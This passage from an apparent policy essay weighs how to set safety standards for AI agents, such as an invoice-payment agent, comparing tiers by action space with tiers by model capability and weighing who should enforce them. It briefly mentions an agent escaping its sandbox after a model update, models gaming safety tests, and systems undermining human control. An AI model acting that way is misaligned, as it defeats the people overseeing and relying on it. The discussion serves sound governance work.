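| Attack success rates for the bare model | Needs the provider, or must run its own tests | The same |
| Incident reports | Alone, for its own service | Only if users report problems |

A standard is hardest to apply to open-source projects, because their developers usually cannot see who runs the agent, what it can access or whether it has gone wrong, and cannot stop every copy. Yet Bengio and colleagues say that the assistant OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Open-source developers can still provide safe default settings, tests and clear warnings. Whoever connects the agent to a bank account should take on a developer's duties, because nobody else knows that the agent has that access.

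Rules designed for banks can also be impossible for a tiny company to follow literally. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes several layers of checking for high-risk uses. The people who run the agent assess it, a separate team challenges them, internal auditors check both, and sometimes an outside assessor follows. A company with three employees can't form three independent departments, so it would have to hire an outside assessor. AIUC has a commercial interest in that outcome because it is the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Small firms could share a tester to reduce the cost.

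### One floor or several tiers

The simplest standard sets the same minimum requirements for every agent. Bengio and colleagues come close to this with ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. An advantage of this approach is that the rules apply after a capability jump even if nobody notices it. The requirements are hard to choose, though, because rules light enough for an agent that sorts holiday photos would be too weak for one that runs a power station. Quarterly outside tests, for example, would be excessive for the photo agent.

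Setting tiers by action space avoids this problem because agents that can do more damage face stricter requirements. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board suggests suitable measures of action space, including the types of financial action an agent can take, the size and speed of its transactions, and the sensitivity of the records it can read. The accounting firm can work out its tier in an hour, and it will know when the tier changes because it usually adds the tools and raises the limits itself.

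However, a new model does not change that tier, even if the invoice agent can now get out of its sandbox and reach systems it was not given access to. AIUC's answer is to reassess the agent after any "material change", which includes a new model version or a newly identified capability. That works for upgrades the firm chooses, but somebody has to tell the firm about an unannounced update or a newly discovered ability.

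Others would sort by the model. Existing laws do so through computing thresholds, and Ansari describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to use test scores in four cognitive areas instead. In practice, a model moves to a higher capability tier only when somebody measures its improvement and admits it, although in principle it would move as soon as it improved. METR's November review suggests that even Anthropic may have been slow to recognise that its models had crossed a threshold.

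Capability is also a poor guide to an agent's ordinary risks. Tiers based on capability would place a very strong model that can only read a public website in a strict tier and a weak model with a 500,000-euro payment limit in a lenient one. It makes more sense to set the tier by action space and use capability measurements from model providers and public testing bodies to decide when to retest.

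### Who writes and enforces the rules

Staufer and colleagues conclude from their index that voluntary reporting is not enough and structured requirements may be needed. Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Both arguments support mandatory rules, the second especially, because the connection check that would have prevented several break-ins was cheap and well known.

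Ansari cites two reasons to hold back. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on model providers before regulating the firms that build on their models. O'Keefe and Frazier would delay a rule until automation makes compliance cheap enough. Such a delay suits some requirements better than others. Running a script that requests a payment of 5,001 euros is already cheap, but hiring skilled attackers to test the agent may stay expensive for years, and the invoice agent can lose money while the rule is delayed.

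Companies also influence the laws that bind them. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better, but cited its support for California's SB 53 as evidence that it accepts costly rules.

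After a capability jump, the three approaches would fail differently. A law can force a provider to warn its customers, but changing a number written into the law may take years. An industry body can revise its tests within weeks, but a company that ignores them loses little. An insurer has a financial reason to notice a jump but needs information from the model provider to notice it. AIUC also opposes universal numerical thresholds and would let each financial institution decide which risks it accepts. Two certified agents could then carry very different risks, so a public body would still have to set the minimum.

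Law should require providers to share information and developers to report incidents. A technical body should keep the tests and numbers current, and certifiers should check compliance. Insurers can add pressure where losses are ordinary enough to price.

### Whether a baseline is enough for the most capable agents

Some people doubt that any checklist can make the strongest agents safe. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" for the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. She notes that several researchers and industry leaders want to slow AI development soon. If these doubts are justified, a certificate for a very capable agent could do harm by making the agent look safer than anyone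 can show it to be.

Ansari's ratings of safeguards give some support to this view. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state-level user. None was rated adequate against a state-level organisation that ran the model itself. These ratings concern human adversaries, but an agent with comparable hacking skills might defeat many of the same safeguards.

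The objection is much weaker for the invoice agent, because the bank can cap its payments. For an agent that could break into the bank, the correct conclusion of an assessment might be that nobody should deploy it yet, and a standard needs to allow for that conclusion.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on society's ability to withstand failures, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want institutions to reform in response. Bengio and colleagues have also made societal resilience a separate research priority, because efforts to prevent harm have not been enough.

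Banks could make payments more resilient by checking whether the name on an invoice matches the account, holding unusual transfers for a day and helping each other recover stolen money. These measures would protect the wholesaler even from an agent that met no standard, including one built by a criminal. They would also work if nobody noticed a capability jump, as long as the banks had put them in place beforehand.
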